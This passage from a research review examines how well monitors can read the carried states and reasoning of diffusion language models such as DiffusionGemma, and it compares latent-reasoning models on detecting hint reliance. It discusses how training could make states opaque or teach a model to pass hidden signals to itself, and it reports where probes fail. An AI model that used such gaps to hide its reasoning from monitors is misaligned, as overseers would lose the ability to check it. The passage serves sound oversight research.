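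The clue is coarse, however. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded the sampler's choices on 686 prompts and found only a partial tendency to work from left to right. The sampler accepted about 13 to 26 content tokens at once, and in some kinds of text up to 72% of token pairs settled in the same step, so the record does not show which token in those pairs came first.

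### Monitoring the finished answers

Engels and colleagues also tested whether a monitor can learn as much from DiffusionGemma's answers as from Gemma's. They used the public part of a test suite by Guan and colleagues, who define monitorability as how well a monitor can infer a property of a model's behaviour from its outputs. In some tests, the prompt contains a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether it influenced the model. In others, every way of solving the problem requires one of a few known theorems, and the monitor has to find evidence that the model used one.

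The two models scored about the same. DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter in every test. Shorter reasoning is normally harder to monitor, so the comparison may slightly understate how informative DiffusionGemma's text is.

Only six of the twelve public datasets allowed a comparison, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. Five were excluded because at least one of the models reacted too little to the change in the prompt. The sixth was excluded because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it. It was the only dataset that tests for deception about a completed task, so the comparison doesn't cover that kind of deception.

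The monitor also read only the finished reasoning and answers, which usually ran over several canvases. Output this long passes through ordinary text every 256 tokens, much as it would in an autoregressive model. The test does not show how well a monitor could follow reasoning within one canvas, and Engels and colleagues list this among their main limitations.

Giving the monitor the intermediate states would help, but it would also lengthen the monitor's input. Eight candidates at each of 256 positions over 12 steps come to 24,576 token names per canvas, 96 times the length of the finished text, though the 3% cut would usually leave far fewer.

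### How far the result depends on this model

Engels and colleagues warn that their findings depend heavily on DiffusionGemma's architecture and training. The model builds its carried state out of token embeddings, which biases the state towards things that have names. They expect a different design, or extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes, could make the state much more opaque. Future models may also use larger canvases, with more room for reasoning between readable texts.

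DiffusionGemma's final training stage used reinforcement learning to reward good answers and also taught the model to finish in fewer steps. According to the *Technical Report*, this stage raised the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20, largely by making the predictions more certain. That may be one reason the cut does so little damage, since a confident prediction has most of its probability on one token and loses little when the cut removes the rest. Applying the same cut to the model from before this stage would test this explanation.

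So far, reinforcement learning and a readable state have coexisted in one model. But even a confident state could mislead a reader, because further training could still teach the model to use clear tokens as signals to its own next step. Soft-masking carries the same risk.

### The same test on other carried states

The cut works on DiffusionGemma because the state is already a weighted list of tokens before the model turns it into a vector. Other pathways differ in how close they come to this:

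| Carried state | What a person can list | What a comparable test would require |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-masking | All candidates and their weights | No cut, only a classification of the candidates |
| DSL-LLaDA | Token weights computed from each vector | Cutting the weights and rebuilding the vector from them |
| CADD | The nearest token embeddings, once the noise is low | Rebuilding the vector from those tokens and fresh noise |
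| Loopholing and CSRR | Token scores from the output layer, mainly at masks | Rebuilding each hidden state from its top tokens |
| CCDD | Little without a decoder for the encoder's vectors | A decoder that also works on noisy vectors |
| LADD | Nothing directly | Generating many texts from the same latents and comparing them |
| MetaState | Nothing directly | Probes or a trained decoder, checked by changing the memory |

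Soft-masking already passes only named candidates. Researchers don't yet know whether these candidates are mostly guesses about the final text, as in DiffusionGemma, but could find out by running the WildChat classification unchanged.

Loopholing and CSRR pass final hidden states to the next step. The output layer can translate these into token scores, which researchers call the logit lens when they use it to inspect a network's internal vectors. But two hidden states with the same top eight tokens and the same probabilities can still differ in ways that affect the next step. In loopholing, the translation is especially doubtful at committed positions, which are not included in the training loss. CSRR's added attention may also use information that the token scores don't reflect.

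Researchers could still try a version of the cut by training a small network to reconstruct each hidden state from its top eight tokens and their probabilities, then generating text using only the reconstructions. If Sudoku accuracy and text quality held up, the carried state would be little more than a list of candidates. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the reconstructions might lack information the model needs or might only be unfamiliar to it, like the strict cuts that sent DiffusionGemma into loops. Training the model briefly on the reconstructed states would help separate these two explanations. The outcome could well vary by task, as it did when Deschenaux and colleagues replaced loopholing's hidden state with an averaged embedding.

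MetaState's memory has no output layer to translate it. A probe, such as the linear model that recovered intermediate numbers from the memory, finds only what researchers have trained it to find. Engels and colleagues hope that natural language autoencoders and activation oracles will help with states of this kind. Both use a language model trained to describe internal vectors in words. These descriptions can be fluent but wrong, so researchers would have to test them by changing the memory and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

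### Indirect evidence from latent chains of thought

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared these tools on autoregressive models that reason in vectors. One model, CODI, feeds its final hidden state back as the next input for a few steps before it writes an answer, much as loopholing feeds its state back between denoising steps. Another, SIM-CoT, also trains a decoder to turn each vector into a written reasoning step. No study has compared the tools on the carried states of masked diffusion models, and this evidence is indirect because the tested models have only about a billion parameters and carry one vector at a time along the text, rather than hundreds in parallel.

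Ferreira and colleagues trained the models to exploit hints that contained the correct answer. A monitor then had to tell whether a hint had changed the model's answer, without seeing what the model would have written otherwise. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the monitor ranks a case of reliance on the hint above a case without it, so 0.5 is chance. The monitors learned from GSM8K and from ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. SVAMP and SIQA are similar tests they had not seen. (The GSM8K and ECQA values follow from the published scores on the unseen tests and the reported changes.)

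| Model and what the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning: the text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CODI: the answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI: vectors translated by the logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI: activations at the answer | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT: activations at the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

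On the mathematics questions, translating the vectors into tokens recovered most of what the monitor lost without written reasoning. The translations often contained numbers from the calculation. On the common-sense questions, the translations were mostly unreadable fragments and did not help. SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder did no better on these questions, producing the same empty phrase about "People" for every vector. Those vectors may have contained little to read, since other researchers found that removing them does not reduce accuracy on such questions.

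Probes of the activations did best overall, but they used activations from when the network was writing its answer, so their success does not show that the carried vectors can be read. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also tested both kinds of monitor on the reasoning alone. In mathematics, probes of the latent vectors mostly beat monitors that read the translated text, so the vectors evidently held some information about the hint that was lost in translation. Such loss is the main worry about reading loopholing or CSRR through the output layer.

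Probes can also fail on text unlike their training data. On the unseen common-sense questions, the probe for CODI fell from 0.91 to 0.74 and the one for SIM-CoT from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. A probe for MetaState's memory could fail in the same way, and someone relying on the probe could not detect the failure from the memory itself.
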